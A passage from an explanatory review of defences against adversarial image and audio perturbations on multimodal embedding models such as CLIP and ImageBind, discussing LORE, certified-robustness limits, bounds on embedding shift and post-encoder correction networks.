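A small ρ keeps the new encoder close to the old one, and a larger ρ allows more robustness at the expense of clean accuracy. To enforce the limit, LORE trains a second, much smaller network that sets a penalty λ(x) for each image. The quantity to minimise becomes

max over δ of |f(x + δ) − f₀(x)|² + λ(x) (|f(x) − f₀(x)|² − ρ|f₀(x)|²)

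The penalty grows for images that exceed the limit and shrinks for those well within it, so training focuses on the clean embeddings that have drifted too far.

In tests on CLIP, LORE had higher robust accuracy than the fixed penalty at similar clean accuracy. Training took two passes through ImageNet, or five through a subset of it, on eight high-end graphics processors. The attacks used the trained encoder's weights, as they did in tests of other fine-tuning methods.

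Khodabandeh and colleagues prove that the limit keeps a clean image's cosine similarity to any vector within 2√ρ of its original value. With ρ at 0.1, a value they used, this bound is 0.63, though a tighter calculation gives 0.32. On ImageBind, true image–text pairs have an average similarity of 0.29 and random pairs 0.09, so a change of 0.32 could reverse a ranking. To guarantee that a lead of 0.20 survives, each similarity must change by less than 0.10, which by the tighter calculation requires a ρ of about 0.01. At larger values, the evidence that existing systems keep working comes from tests of clean accuracy, not from the theorem.

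Newer work still uses these methods as standard baselines. *ReACT-CLIP*, from August 2026, reports average clean accuracy of 66.5% for CLIP, 65.4% for its own add-on, 54.4% for FARE and 43.2% for TeCoA. Sawai and Zhou cite Robust CLIP and LORE as examples of fine-tuning that keeps the embeddings of altered images close to the original clean embeddings.

### Is there a right distance?

Each of these results shows only that certain attacks failed. Certified robustness would require a proof that no attack within a given budget can succeed. For an embedding model, the proof might guarantee that if two inputs differ by at most r, their embeddings differ by at most γ.

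Zhang and colleagues argue that no single value of r can work, extending an argument others made for image classifiers. They measure the difference between two images by the largest change to any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. One of their altered images differs from the original by more than 0.3 but still looks like it, while another differs by less than 0.3 but shows something different. A guarantee with r below 0.3 doesn't cover the first image, and one with r above 0.3 forces the model to treat the second as a match for the original.

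Similar cases are easy to construct. Brightening an entire photograph by 0.35 leaves its meaning unchanged. Writing "closed" in pale letters across a shop window changes the picture's meaning, even though it might change no pixel by more than 0.25.

The argument shows that a limit on pixel changes can't define sameness of meaning, but it doesn't rule out useful protection against small changes. A change of 0.3 is about 77/255, whereas most of the image attacks in these studies used between 1/255 and 32/255. A guarantee that held up to 16/255 would force attackers to make larger, more noticeable changes, and few photographs would change their meaning within that limit. TeCoA and Robust CLIP are already partly robust, with about 32% accuracy at 4/255, where CLIP has none.

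Partial robustness can also help when it is too weak to protect a ranking. For example, an image might have a similarity of 0.29 to its true label and 0.09 to the attacker's target. If all embeddings have length 1 and no permitted perturbation can move the image's embedding by more than γ, its similarity to the target can rise to at most 0.09 + γ, and its similarity to the true label can fall no lower than 0.29 − γ.

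| γ | Highest possible match with the target | Lowest possible match with the true label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| 0.30 | 0.39 | −0.01 |

With a γ of 0.05, the true label is certain to rank above the target. At 0.15, the attacker might still fool a classifier but would struggle to control an image generator. In the query-based attack on ImageBind, false matches averaging 0.26 never made the target the top label for a generated picture. Even a γ of 0.30 would rule out matches of 0.96, like those in the white-box attacks.

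Zhang and colleagues also doubt that a guarantee could stop an attacker from creating a closer match than any true pair, because true pairs match so weakly. The calculation supports their doubt for large values of γ. In this example, γ must stay below 0.20 to keep the false match under 0.29.

The distance argument is stronger for sound. A phrase at 1% of full amplitude can change what a recording means to anyone who can hear it, and the same 1% is a typical limit on the changes an attack can make to sound. An encoder that ignored every change of that size would miss the phrase. Images pose a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues note that some tasks depend on differences smaller than those a robust encoder would ignore.

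Existing certification methods mostly apply to classifiers with a fixed set of answers, so they don't directly cover an embedding that many different systems will use. When Zhang and colleagues published their attack, they knew of no multi-modal embedding model with certified robustness. *CLIPure* mentions a later proposal to certify CLIP-based classification by smoothing, which typically means averaging a model's answers over many noisy copies of an input.

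### Defences for sound and for three-modality encoders

Zhang and colleagues tried JPEG compression and detection on ImageBind and AudioCLIP, and Akbarian and colleagues ran their tests on ImageBind. Although these models accept sound, both groups tested only with images. CLIPure and COLA were designed for CLIP, which has no audio encoder, and LORE trains image encoders.

Liao and colleagues did include recordings. They defended ImageBind, LanguageBind and UniBind across six modalities, leaving the encoders frozen and adding a small network after each one. The added network, h, first learns to reproduce the encoder's normal output by minimising

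|h(f(x)) − f(x)|²

The defence then trains on perturbed inputs. Liao and colleagues compared three objectives for this stage. The first pulls the perturbed input's embedding towards the clean input's embedding, as FARE does. The second trains the perturbed input's embedding to match the correct category, as TeCoA does. The third is a contrastive loss that groups clean and perturbed inputs of the same category.

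The method trains less than 1% as many parameters as the full model has. Liao and colleagues report that it raises robust accuracy by up to 47.3 percentage points at a perturbation size of 4/255, with clean accuracy the same or better. The largest gain may not apply to audio. For most datasets they used a training set five times the size of the test set, but they trained on all of ESC-50, an audio dataset, because it is small. This implies that the training data included the test recordings, which would inflate the audio results.

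It also matters whether the attack included the added network. Liao and colleagues define a successful attack in terms of the frozen encoder alone. If they also computed the test attacks using only that encoder, the attacker didn't know about the defence.

A network placed after the encoder has a further limitation, which CLIPure shares. If an altered photograph of a dog gets exactly the same embedding as a real photograph of a piano, then

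f(x_dog + δ) = f(x_piano), so h(f(x_dog + δ)) = h(f(x_piano))

A network that corrects embeddings cannot separate an altered input from a genuine one if both have the same embedding, because the information that would distinguish them is gone. It can help only when the altered embedding is unusual in some way, for instance because it has moved from the region of image embeddings towards the text embeddings. Attacks designed to copy the embedding of a real or generated picture, such as CrossFire, leave less to detect.

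*RLBind* (2025) retrains LanguageBind in two stages and tests it on images, sounds, thermal images and video. It reports higher accuracy on clean and adversarial inputs than the original model and other fine-tuning methods. The training changes the encoder itself, so this defence can act before the distinguishing information is lost.

Neither study covers CLAP or the newer embedders that start from Qwen2.5-Omni. Training on small perturbations may give little protection against the generated sounds that Torp and colleagues used to mislead CLAP, because those sounds replace the whole recording.
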